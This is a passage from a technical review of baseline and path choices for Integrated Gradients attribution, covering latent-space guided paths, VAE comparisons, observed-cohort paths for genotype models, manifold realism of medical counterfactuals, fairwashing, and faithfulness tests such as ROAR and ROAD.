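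A latent path can temporarily change pixels that are identical in the image and the baseline. With a black baseline, this could be an advantage, because the path can brighten the black parts of the image and so register their effect. With a counterfactual baseline, it is a drawback, because the decoder can temporarily alter healthy tissue and leave attribution there. Geiger and colleagues' guarantee that no attribution falls outside the changed region no longer holds, because its proof needs the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in front of the integral. Combining a good counterfactual with a curved path may therefore be worse than using the counterfactual alone.

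### Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients

Neither the straight latent path nor the shortest curve depends on the classifier. Guided Integrated Gradients, an earlier method that works directly on pixels, uses the classifier's gradients to choose its path. At each step it changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients, to avoid places where large, erratic gradients would add noise to the map.

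Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, argue that changing a few pixels at a time leads off the manifold, because neighbouring pixels in real images change together. On the circle, take the data point at 45 degrees, where both features are 0.71. Raising the first feature alone by 0.1 puts the point 0.07 outside the circle. Moving it by 0.1 along the circle's tangent, which changes both features, puts it only 0.005 outside. Kim and colleagues therefore apply the guided rule to latent coordinates, each of which controls many pixels at once. Their algorithm is:

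1. Encode the input and the baseline to get the codes z and z′, and start at z′.
2. Decode the current code and compute the classifier's output for the image.
3. Work back through the classifier and the decoder to get the gradient of the output with respect to each latent coordinate.
4. Select the 5% of coordinates with the smallest gradients, ignoring sign.
5. Move only those coordinates towards their values in z, by a fixed fraction η of the remaining distance.
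6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the path has its planned number of steps, 200 in the experiments.
7. Replace the first decoded image with the true baseline and the last with the true input.
8. For each pixel, multiply its gradient at every image by its change to the next image, and add up the results.

#### The perfect autoencoder

The mathematical argument for this method depends on what Kim and colleagues call the perfect autoencoder assumption, which has three parts. First, the autoencoder reproduces every point on the data manifold exactly, so D(E(x)) = x. Second, the set of the decoder's possible outputs is exactly the data manifold. Third, every latent direction changes the image differently, so no coordinate is redundant.

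Under this assumption, any latent path stays on the manifold, but that follows at once from the second part. It holds equally for the straight latent path, the shortest curve and a random walk through the codes, so it gives no reason to prefer the guided path. Real VAEs meet none of the three conditions exactly. A black baseline doesn't fit the assumption either, since no photograph of a pet is plain black. Kim and colleagues say that they don't guarantee membership of the true manifold and that imperfect VAEs still help in practice. (The flow-based method in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) also comes without a proof that its paths stay on the manifold.)

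A coordinate with no effect on the image has a gradient of zero, so step 4 selects it first. As written, the algorithm also doesn't exclude coordinates that have already reached their target, so if 5% of the coordinates had no effect, the rule would select them at every step and the image would not change until the end.

#### The final jump

Fixing both endpoints to real images makes the attributions add up to roughly f(x) − f(x′), but it also makes the last step different from the others. If z* is the last code before the end, that step goes from D(z*) to the true input x, and the change splits into two parts:

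x − D(z*) = (x − D(z)) + (D(z) − D(z*))

The first bracket is the reconstruction error. The second is the effect of the latent coordinates that the algorithm hasn't moved all the way. These are likely to be the coordinates with large gradients, because step 4 repeatedly defers them. The final jump can therefore include both the features that matter most to the classifier and the VAE's reconstruction error.

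Suppose f = x₁·x₂ and the input is (1, 1). The VAE reconstructs it as (0.9, 0.9), and the last decoded image on the path is (0.8, 0.6). The gradients there are 0.6 for x₁ and 0.8 for x₂.

| Part of the jump | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Unfinished coordinates | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

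Reconstruction error accounts for 0.14 of the 0.44 in attributions. The true change in output is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, so the attributions fall 0.08 short because the algorithm uses one gradient for the whole jump. Splitting the jump into smaller steps would recover the missing part but would still attribute part of the change to reconstruction error. Kim and colleagues found that this shortfall was 10% smaller than for guided paths in pixel space on ImageNet and about 30% smaller on the other two datasets.

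Some of Kim and colleagues' other results suggest that much of the attribution arises near the end of the path. On 100 ImageNet photographs, one classifier's probability for the correct class averaged only 0.05 over the whole path. They observe that the method's large gradients occur mainly close to the input, and they count this as a strength because the object is fully formed there. They also describe some of the earlier images on the path as "artifact-like".

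The method's success may owe more to an implicit change of baseline than to a realistic path. This would be the case if most of the attribution comes from the last few steps, because the image just before them would then act much like a generated baseline that has the right background but lacks the decisive features. Reporting the share of the attribution that comes from the final jump would help to settle this, as would running ordinary IG from the last decoded image.

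### Results on nine combinations of data and classifier

Kim and colleagues compared path methods on three datasets (370 pet photographs, 500 flowers and 500 ImageNet images) with three classifiers. The main comparison uses a VAE from MAR, an image generator trained on ImageNet. The table shows DiffID scores, where higher is better.

| Data and classifier | IG | Straight latent path | Shortest latent curve | Guided, in pixels | Guided, in latent space |
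|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.360 | 0.349 | 0.363 | 0.464 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.495 | 0.485 | 0.556 | 0.591 |
| Pets, InceptionV1 | 0.344 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.359 | 0.431 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.189 | 0.239 |
| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.308 | 0.307 | 0.254 | 0.346 |
| Flowers, InceptionV1 | 0.255 | 0.251 | 0.246 | 0.255 | 0.313 |
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.136 | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.271 |
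| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV1 | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.277 | 0.328 |

The straight latent path does worse than IG in all nine settings, and the shortest curve does worse in eight. Decoding the path through a VAE therefore doesn't by itself improve this measure. The guided latent path beats IG in all nine settings, by 0.03 to 0.13, and in eight of them it has the best score of any method tested. The exception is pets with VGG16, where IG² scores 0.608.

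The guided rule accounts for part of this success. On ImageNet, applying it to pixels produces most of the improvement over IG, and moving it to latent space adds another 0.02 to 0.05. On pets and flowers, guided pixel paths are sometimes better than IG and sometimes worse, and only guided latent paths improve on it consistently. Combining the guided rule with a latent path works better than using either alone, but the experiments don't show why a decoder helps a guided path when it slightly harms an unguided one.

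The table is not a fair test of shortest curves, because Kim and colleagues ran only two rounds of the search, whereas Zaher and colleagues allowed up to 300. The resulting curves may therefore differ little from the straight latent line. Even with two rounds, the search took 47 seconds per image, compared with 5 for the guided latent path, 2 for the straight latent path and 1 for IG. Kim and colleagues' classifiers were also trained on real photographs, which exposes every latent method to the reconstruction error that Zaher and colleagues' setup avoided.

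All the methods in the table start from the same black baseline, so the table isolates the effect of the path better than most comparisons do. But it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with a better baseline. In the ImageNet results from *Spectral Integrated Gradients*, replacing black with a blurred copy of the input raised plain IG's DiffID by slightly more than the largest gain in this table, though the two studies aren't directly comparable.

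A larger run with 5,000 ImageNet images and ResNet18 gave similar results, with 0.267 for the guided latent path, 0.253 for guided pixels and 0.154 for IG. Kim and colleagues also measured how much the maps change when the classifier's weights are randomised. The guided latent path scored 0.63, guided pixels 0.31 and IG 0.07, where higher means more change. This rules out a map that depends only on the decoder. However, the guided paths are computed from the classifier's gradients, so randomising the weights changes the path as well as the gradients along it, and higher scores are to be expected.

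On the flower photographs, the method highlighted watermarks that often appear with certain classes, such as sunflowers. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier uses the watermarks. This is plausible, but they don't report testing whether removing the watermarks changes the predictions.

### Four VAEs compared

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments with VAEs from three more image generators, Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and Kandinsky 2.1, all trained on much larger collections of captioned pictures from the internet. For ImageNet and ResNet18, the results were:

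| VAE | Reconstruction error | DiffID, straight steps | DiffID, spherical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAR | 0.00337 | 0.271 | 0.263 |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 0.00353 | 0.247 | 0.254 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.00275 | 0.260 | 0.264 |
| Kandinsky 2.1 | 0.00247 | 0.236 | 0.233 |

Spherical steps, which move codes along an arc instead of a straight line, made no consistent difference. Kandinsky has the lowest reconstruction error and the lowest DiffID. With straight steps, two of the four VAEs do worse than the 0.254 that the guided rule achieves on pixels without a generator. Whether the latent space helps in this setting therefore depends on the choice of VAE.

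Kandinsky has the lowest score in six of the nine settings with straight steps, but the highest for flowers with VGG16. Across all the settings, the average correlation between reconstruction error and DiffID was 0.41, so if anything larger errors went with better scores. With only four VAEs per setting, this is weak evidence of a trend, but it does show that reconstruction error is a poor basis for choosing a VAE for this purpose. In the brain scan experiments by Senellart and colleagues, the model that copied its input best was also a poor choice, because it copied the disease. That explanation doesn't apply here, since the path is supposed to end at a faithful copy of the input. Kim and colleagues suggest that the match between the VAE's training data and the images matters more, which fits MAR's good results on ImageNet.

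### Paths through observed samples

A path can also stay close to the data without a generator by stepping from one real example to the next. If the data lie on a unit circle, a straight line between two points 90 degrees apart passes up to 0.29 inside the circle, while a path of nine 10-degree steps stays within 0.004 of it. Enhanced Integrated Gradients included such a path for splicing data, and Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026) later applied the idea to a Parkinson's disease classifier in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*.

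The classifier uses a brain scan and 1,654 genetic variants. A person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of each variant, and the network looks up a learned vector for each of these values. There is no vector for half a copy, so IG can't follow a straight line between two genotypes. It has to run between the looked-up vectors instead, and the route between them still has to be chosen.

Niwarthana and colleagues link each person in the training data to the five people whose genotypes differ from theirs at the fewest variants. They find the shortest chain of people from a healthy control to the patient and integrate along the straight segments between neighbouring people's vectors. Because the segments join end to end, the attributions add up to the difference in output between patient and control. They average the attributions over several controls. To avoid crediting variants that are the same in the patient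 and the control, they allow only intermediate people who match both at those variants, and use the straight line from control to patient if no such chain exists.

This restriction is hard to reconcile with the size of the dataset. A typical patient differs from the control on 612 variants and agrees on about 1,040. Hardly any unrelated person among the 217 should match both the patient and the control on all 1,040. Niwarthana and colleagues report an average of 4.1 hops per path, but the number of paths that used the direct line matters a great deal.

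The classifier's gradients had an average size of 2.81 along the straight line and 1.12 along the path through observed people, and they varied almost ten times more from one step to the next on the straight line. The two methods shared only 38% of their 100 highest-ranked variants, so the choice of path changes the explanation considerably.

The deletion and insertion scores use two ways of removing variants because each favours a different kind of method. One resets variants individually, as if they were independent. The other replaces the altered genotype with the nearest one in the data, which favours paths that pass through observed people's genotypes.

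| Method | Deletion, individual | Insertion, individual | Deletion, nearest observed | Insertion, nearest observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Shapley values with observed replacements | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Path through observed people | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The observed path clearly beats IG even on the test designed to favour its competitors, but it is about level with Shapley values that use real genotypes as replacements. An ablation on the second test suggests that restricting the path to observed genotypes matters more than averaging over controls. The deletion score worsened from 0.35 to 0.42 without the restriction and to 0.37 without the averaging.

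In the most informative experiment, Niwarthana and colleagues knew the correct answer because they combined real human DNA sequences into artificial genomes and made the disease depend on 30 variants. They then measured how well each method ranked those variants (1 is perfect and 0.018 is chance).

| How the variants act | Training examples | IG | Path through observed genomes |
|---|---|---|---|
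| Separately | 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| With interactions | 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| With interactions | 500 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| With interactions | 200 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

When the variants act separately, the path makes no difference, as the theory predicts. When they interact, the observed path does much better. With 200 examples, roughly the size of the real dataset, both methods miss most of the variants, so Niwarthana and colleagues treat their rankings for real patients as weak evidence about any single variant.

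The approach depends on having enough similar examples. In this dataset, a patient and the nearest other person still differ on an average of 198 variants, and the segments between people pass through combinations of variants that nobody has. The problem would be worse for photographs, since pictures of different dogs rarely line up and each segment would be a cross-fade between two of them. A decoder can fill such gaps with generated images, provided they are realistic.

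## Whether the generated baselines lie on the data manifold

Papers on generated baselines often call them on-manifold, but the term can stand for three different claims:

- The decoder can produce the baseline, so x′ = D(z) for some code z.
- The baseline lies near real data.
- The baseline lies where training has constrained the classifier enough for its gradients to mean something.

An image produced by a decoder is always in the decoder's range, but it isn't necessarily close to real data. Suppose real data have two equal features, which lie between 0 and 0.3 in healthy patients and between 0.7 and 1 in ill ones. The decoder D(z) = (z, z) reproduces every patient perfectly, but it also turns the code 0.5 into (0.5, 0.5), which resembles no patient, and the code 3 into (3, 3), which is even further from the data. A real image can also lie outside the decoder's range. For example, a VAE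 that produces blurry images can't reproduce a real scan full of fine vessels.

Gradients may be uninformative even at an image near real data, such as an adversarial example. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay et al., 2022) proves that this can happen exactly on the manifold. The proof uses the tangent space, the set of directions in which an image can change slightly and stay realistic. On a circle, the tangent space at a point is the line that touches the circle there. The paper constructs a dataset and an idealised two-layer network that classifies every test point correctly. The gradient lies in the tangent space at more than 49% of the points and is perpendicular to it at more than 49%. A perpendicular gradient describes only what would happen if the input left the manifold, where there are no training examples.

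Gradients can also be meaningful far from real data. If engineers train a classifier on noisy and blurred copies of its training images, its behaviour on noise and blur is no longer pure extrapolation.

### Codes that no training example uses

Blur moves nearly every VAE output slightly away from real images, but the decoder can also produce outputs much further away. In their survey of the theory, *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with perfect reconstructions still hasn't learned the manifold. The encoder may use only part of the latent space, and the decoder never trains on the rest, so codes from the unused part can decode to anything. The decoder in the two-feature example has this problem at 0.5 and 3.

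Their remedy is to train a second generative model on the codes of real data. This model learns which codes are in use, and together with the decoder it describes the data manifold. Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, work this way. The guided latent paths of Kim and colleagues use only the VAE from such generators, leaving out the part that could distinguish used codes from unused ones. A large, well-trained image generator therefore gives less assurance that the baselines lie on the manifold than one might expect.

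A search can carry a code out of the used region even if it starts inside. Suppose the codes of real images are spread like a standard normal distribution in 512 dimensions. Nearly all of them then lie between 20 and 25 units from the origin, since √512 is about 22.6. If a search moves every coordinate by 1, in a direction unrelated to its current value, the squared distance doubles from about 512 to 1,024 and the code ends up 32 units out. Practically no training code lies there. With the learning rate that Geiger and colleagues used for manometry and brain scans, Adam can cover this distance in ten of the 50 permitted steps. A penalty on the code's distance from the origin would help. (Some of the movement may be harmless. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues explain that VAEs often leave some coordinates unused, and the decoder learns to ignore those.)

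### Small steps that change the label but not the class

The decoder doesn't rule out changes that make the classifier predict "healthy" without removing the disease from the image. Suppose that each of 512 latent coordinates changes the log-odds of "healthy" by 0.2 per unit. With a learning rate of 0.1, Adam's first step raises the log-odds by 512 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 10, which takes the probability of "healthy" from 1% to over 99%. But each coordinate has moved by a tenth of the prior's standard deviation, so the image may hardly have changed.

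Adversarial attacks on pixels also add up many tiny effects. An attack can change fewer values in a code of 512 numbers than in an image of 262,144 pixels, so the decoder offers some protection. This protection shrinks as the code grows, and VAEs that reconstruct photographs well often use codes with thousands of numbers.

### Data with gaps and rare cases

The usual latent space is a single connected region without holes, but the data may have a different shape. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues use the example of data on a circle with a one-dimensional latent space. The encoder has to cut the circle somewhere, so neighbouring points on either side of the cut get codes at opposite ends of the line. If the healthy image closest to the one being explained lies just across the cut, a search near the original image's code won't find it.

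Extra latent dimensions solve this problem. If the manifold has k dimensions, a latent space with 2k + 1 is enough to hold it without cuts. But extra dimensions don't help when the data consist of separate pieces, as distinct classes may. Decoders are continuous, so as the code moves from one piece to another, the decoded image has to cross the gap between them. In the two-feature example, it passes through (0.5, 0.5). A counterfactual search moves from one class to another, and if it stops as soon as the label switches, it may well stop in the gap. This matters less where mild cases connect the healthy to the severely ill.

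The survey describes a remedy that Tanielian and colleagues proposed for GANs. They reject images at which the generator's output changes unusually fast, because the output has to change a lot over a short stretch of latent space to jump a gap in the data. One could apply the same check to a decoded baseline. Other designs replace the normal prior with several clusters, or use several encoder and decoder pairs that each cover part of the data.

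Rare cases lead to a different kind of error. If five of 10,000 training scans show a pacemaker, failing to reconstruct pacemakers barely raises a VAE's average loss. The baseline for a patient with a pacemaker may then show a healthy chest without one. This baseline could pass any test of realism and still be the wrong reference for the patient, because IG will attribute to the pacemaker whatever effect it has on the classifier, and a reader may mistake it for part of the disease.

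### Ways to measure closeness

The simplest substitute for distance to the true manifold is average squared pixel distance to real images, but this favours bland averages. If V is the average squared distance between a real image and the dataset mean, two random real images are 2V apart on average, while the mean image is only V from a real one, so the measure rates a grey blur as more typical than a photograph. Distance to the nearest real image is a better measure but has a similar bias, since blur removes detail that would rarely match any neighbour. It would also give a perfect score to a memorised copy of another patient's scan.

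Another option is perceptual distance, which compares two images by the features that a trained network extracts from them. Kim and colleagues used a version called LPIPS to measure how far each image on a path is from the input. Their guided latent path stayed closer to the input than the guided pixel path did, on average over 100 ImageNet photographs. They acknowledge that LPIPS doesn't measure distance from the manifold directly. It measures similarity to one image, so if the input is a photograph of a dog, an adversarial copy of it would score much better than a real photograph of a different dog.

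One can also pass the image through the VAE and check how closely the output matches it, but Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues show that an autoencoder can reconstruct some off-manifold points perfectly. In the two-feature example, if the encoder returns only the first feature, the off-manifold point (0.5, 0.5) comes back unchanged.

#### Likelihood

A generative model's estimate of how probable an image is, p(x), can be a misleading test of whether a baseline lies on the data manifold, though it seems the most principled one. In 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, including VAEs, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data, than to CIFAR-10 images. In 2020 Serrà and colleagues linked the effect to simplicity. Smooth images with little detail tend to receive high likelihoods,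 so blurring a baseline could raise its likelihood.

The manifold hypothesis suggests a deeper difficulty. Suppose real data have two features, with x₂ always 0 and x₁ following a standard normal distribution. A model describes x₁ with some distribution q and x₂ with a normal distribution of standard deviation s around 0. Its log-likelihood at a data point is

ln q(x₁) − ln s − ½ ln(2π)

The average log-likelihood grows without limit as s shrinks, whatever q is. A model with the correct q and s = 0.1 has an average log-likelihood of −0.04. A second model wrongly gives x₁ a standard deviation of 3, which lowers its average by 0.65, but its smaller s of 0.01 raises the average by 2.30. The second model therefore scores higher, at 1.61, even though about 74% of its samples have x₁ outside the range from −1 to 1, compared with about 32% of the real data.

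The mistake doesn't show up on test data, because they also have x₂ = 0. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues call this manifold overfitting and report a proof by Dai and Wipf that VAEs are subject to it. They also prove that no training method can fully avoid the underlying instability. When a model that spreads its probability over the whole image space comes to match data on a lower-dimensional manifold, its likelihoods must shoot up near the manifold and fall towards zero away from it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues recommend judging a generative model by its samples rather than by its likelihoods. The normalised autoencoder may be a partial exception, since it derives its probabilities from the reconstruction error and has had some success at recognising unfamiliar data.

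### Realism of the medical counterfactuals

Geiger and colleagues compared whole sets of images by their features. They adapted the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure for image generators, which summarises each set by the mean μ and covariance Σ of its features:

distance = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The standard version of this distance uses features from Inception, a network trained on photographs. Geiger and colleagues instead used features from the layer just before the output of their own classifier. The table gives the distance between the baselines and a set of real healthy images.

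| Compared with real healthy images | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other real healthy images | 51.5 | 20.7 | 15.8 |
| Real images of disease | 1,038.2 | 414.1 | 1,239.8 |
| Diffusion counterfactuals | 599.1 | 348.0 | 813.7 |
| VAE counterfactuals | 443.2 | 388.1 | 291.1 |

If we take the distance between two healthy sets as the best achievable result, the VAE closes 78% of the gap between diseased and healthy sets on brain scans, 60% on manometry and only 7% on chest X-rays. The diffusion model closes 35%, 45% and 17%, respectively. None of the counterfactuals come close to the distance between two healthy sets. Geiger and colleagues attribute this to small samples, imperfect generators and the patients' own anatomy, which a counterfactual should preserve.

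They take the figures as evidence against adversarial artefacts. This evidence is weak for the VAE because the search used the same classifier. The classifier computes its output from the features being measured, so any search that changes the output to "healthy" must also change those features, whether or not the image looks healthier. The diffusion model doesn't use the classifier, so its smaller improvements are more convincing. Repeating the measurement with features from a separately trained network would be a much better test of the VAE.

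The worry seems justified for the chest X-rays. The searches were short, which suggests that the counterfactuals usually reached the 99% threshold for "healthy". Yet as a group, they are still almost as far from healthy lungs as the diseased images are. The classifier's label seems to have changed while most of its features stayed the same. The VAE's design may have contributed. For chest X-rays only, Geiger and colleagues kept the latent code as a spatial grid because this gave better reconstructions, and a VAE that reconstructs its input well may also reproduce the disease.

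Two more comparisons would help, both using scans passed through the VAE without any search. The distance for healthy scans would show how much of the remaining gap is due to blur, and the distance for diseased scans would show how much the search contributes.

Fréchet distances also compare groups, so they can't show whether one patient's baseline is realistic. They can even be zero when the groups differ greatly. For example, a real feature could be −1 half the time and 1 the other half, while the generated feature follows a standard normal distribution. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the distance is zero, even though many generated values lie near 0, where there are no real ones.

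Geiger and colleagues also measured each counterfactual's average distance to the five nearest healthy images, again in the classifier's features. Counterfactuals closer to healthy images generally had less attribution outside the diseased region, except with the diffusion model on chest X-rays. This is a correlation, and lesion size could affect both quantities. The link is weaker across generators. On brain scans, the diffusion counterfactuals are almost three times as far from healthy scans as the VAE's, but the share of attribution outside the tumour is practically the same.

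#### Where the images changed

The other check is whether the generators changed the diseased region or the whole image. Geiger and colleagues divided the average change per pixel inside the outlined region by the average change outside it. The table lists these ratios beside the share of the total change that falls outside the region, taken from their test of raw difference maps.

| | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
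|---|---|---|---|
| Inside-to-outside ratio, VAE | 3.21 | 1.70 | 3.55 |
| Inside-to-outside ratio, diffusion | 3.15 | 2.07 | 5.37 |
| Share of total change outside, VAE | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Share of total change outside, diffusion | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

All the ratios are above 1, and Geiger and colleagues conclude that the surrounding anatomy stays largely intact. The shares of the total change support this conclusion less well, because the diseased regions are small. If a lesion covers 2% of an image and its pixels change 3.55 times as much as the others, only 7% of the total change falls inside it. A ratio above 1 also doesn't show that the search worked, because a VAE that reconstructs tumours badly would produce such a ratio without any search.

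### Reasons to want realistic references

Bordt and colleagues argue that an attribution is a meaningful explanation only if it lies mostly in the tangent space of the data manifold. To test this, they needed data with a known manifold, so they trained a VAE on handwritten digits and used its decoder to generate a new dataset from ten-dimensional codes. They could then calculate the tangent space at every image from the decoder's derivatives. They measured how much of an attribution lies in the tangent space by dividing the length of its projection onto that space by its full length.

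A random attribution scores about √(10/1,024), or 0.1, on these 1,024-pixel images. The classifier's plain gradient scored 0.31, and the gradient multiplied by the pixel values scored 0.40. Training the classifier to resist adversarial attacks raised the plain gradient's score to 0.68. IG scored higher than the plain gradient on all six datasets.

In a user study, people saw two attributions for the same digit and chose the more structured one. They picked the higher-scoring one 315 times out of 600 and the other 143 times. But a structured attribution isn't necessarily faithful. Bordt and colleagues point out that a random direction in the tangent space also looks structured, though it has nothing to do with the classifier. They therefore treat alignment with the manifold as necessary but not sufficient. Their evidence also concerns attributions rather than baselines, so it supports realistic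 baselines only to the extent that they improve alignment.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives a stronger reason. It proves that for any classifier and almost any chosen explanation, there is another classifier with the same outputs on all real data whose gradients match that explanation. This is possible because real data determine the gradient only along the manifold, and nearly all directions in a high-dimensional input space point away from it. If the manifold has k dimensions and the input has d, the mean squared error between the gradient and the chosen explanation is at most k/d after suitable scaling. The proof covers plain gradients and two related methods, but not IG.

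Their loan example is simple enough to extend to IG. A bank's model computes 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, so it discriminates heavily against women. The bank then gives the model a third input, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 × income, and adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes.

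For example, the input could be a woman with an income of 2, on a convenient scale, and the baseline a man with an income of 1. Both records are realistic, and the ratio of taxes to income stays realistic along the whole line between them. The last column is a preview of the remedy that Anders and colleagues propose, which is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies in the tangent space.

| Feature | Change from baseline | Credit, original model | Credit, altered model | Credit, altered model with projection |
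|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −2 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Income | +1 | 0.1 | 400.1 | 0.09 |
| Taxes | +0.4 | 0 | −400 | 0.01 |
| Total | | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |

With the realistic baseline, the attributions add up to the correct total, but they can still be divided misleadingly among the features. In the altered model, income and taxes receive very large attributions that cancel, and gender looks negligible beside them. With an unrealistic baseline, even the total would be wrong. If the man's record showed no taxes, the altered model's attributions would add up to −401.7.

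Projection brings gender back to the top. It preserves completeness here because it removes only the part of the gradient perpendicular to the path. But with images, projection needs an estimate of the tangent space, and a VAE's estimate has all the weaknesses described above. A baseline from a decoder is therefore not enough to prevent this kind of manipulation.

### What realistic references can hide

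The altered loan model also shows why someone might not want to restrict explanations to realistic inputs. Suppose a new applicant has an income of 2 and a small tax credit, so she pays 0.79 in tax instead of 0.8. The added term is now 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which outweighs the rest of the model and almost guarantees approval. An applicant who pays slightly too much tax would almost certainly be rejected. The projected explanation removes the part of the gradient that would have let the bank see this problem.

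In medicine, the unusual input might be a scan from a new machine. Suppose every training X-ray has the same dark border, and the classifier fails without it. A realistic baseline keeps the border, so IG gives it no attribution, and the problem goes unnoticed until a hospital starts cropping its images. A black or white baseline might reveal the problem, depending on the border's brightness. Attackers can also use inputs off the manifold, so measuring how easily a classifier can be fooled requires testing it on such inputs.

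The dispute over independent and conditional replacement for Shapley values is also about whether an explanation should describe a model's behaviour on inputs that rarely or never occur. A realistic baseline is the natural choice for explaining why a classifier considers a particular patient ill rather than healthy. For an audit, it is safer to add deliberately unrealistic baselines and to run the classifier on cropped, noisy and inconsistent inputs.

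## Whether the explanations become more faithful

A generated baseline can look convincing to a doctor and still produce a map that misrepresents the classifier. Checking the map is hard because nobody knows which pixels the classifier relied on. Researchers use proxy measures instead, and Sarpong and Commey point out that these define faithfulness in ways that aren't equivalent. One measures how far the score drops after removing the top-ranked features, and another measures how well those features preserve the score on their own. A third checks only that the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a test IG passes with any baseline.

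### Problems with the usual tests

Deletion and insertion tests need a value for the missing pixels, so they have a baseline problem of their own. Take the classifier f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the input (0.6, 0.9):

| Value that replaces a removed feature | Drop after removing x₁ | Drop after removing x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For a linear classifier, these drops are also the IG attributions with baselines of 0 and 0.5. IG with a baseline of 0 ranks x₁ first, which is the best possible order when the test fills with 0 but the wrong one when it fills with 0.5. This equality doesn't hold exactly for deep networks, but a baseline can still score better because it resembles the values the test fills in.

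*Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes an earlier comparison in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value. It considers deletion and insertion scores unreliable in their current form. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) still relies on these scores, but computes them with two kinds of replacement.

The altered images also differ from those the classifier was trained on. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images. A ranking can do well on a deletion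 test simply because removing its top pixels produces images unlike the training data.

Localisation tests don't need replacement values, but they measure agreement with people. If a classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a map that marks the label is correct but scores badly. An unfaithful map can also score well. In the tests by Kavak and Wachinger, Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, put its highest-scoring pixel inside the object 91% of the time, more often than any other method. But its attributions had about zero correlation with the changes in output when random groups of pixels were replaced.

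### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues turned retraining into a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method being tested and replace the top-ranked pixels with the mean colour, varying the share replaced from 10% to 90%. They then train networks from scratch on the altered images. The further accuracy falls, the better the method identified pixels that were useful for classification.

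A small simulation shows the benefit of retraining. Four of 16 features were informative, and a deliberately bad ranking put those four last. When features were removed in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until the 12 uninformative features were gone.

On three large photograph collections, IG with a black baseline did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, and no better than an edge detector that ignores the classifier. Averaging the squares of attributions from noisy copies of the image worked far better than random, while averaging without squaring did not. Even squaring a single map made it slightly better than random. Squaring moves pixels with strongly negative attributions from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so some of IG's poor results may come from ranking those pixels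 last rather than from the baseline.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one being explained. If two features carry the same information, removing the one the original classifier used may not lower the retrained network's accuracy. Shih and colleagues likewise note that ROAR measures which features matter in the dataset more than which ones a particular classifier uses. In their version of the test, both GAN baselines and the nearest real images of the target class beat black images and Expected Gradients. GAN baselines with occlusion gave the best result.

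*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another problem with retraining. The new network can learn from the shape of the removed region. Suppose an attribution method traces cats and cars perfectly, and the test paints the traced pixels grey. The grey regions are still shaped like cats and cars, and a new network can recognise them, so accuracy stays high and the perfect map gets a bad score.

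*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes a fix called ROAD ("remove and debias"). It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus some noise, which makes it much harder to tell which pixels are missing. This resembles filling with a conditional generative model, but uses simple interpolation instead. On small photographs, the results with and without retraining agreed well enough that the test can skip retraining and use the original classifier again.

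More recent work, including *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, uses ROAD alongside the older scores. But *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* considers ROAD suitable only for images, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, unlike neighbouring columns in a table of blood tests.

### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive attribution does not reliably mean that raising the feature would raise the score, and that a zero does not reliably mean that the feature doesn't matter, though people often read attributions this way.

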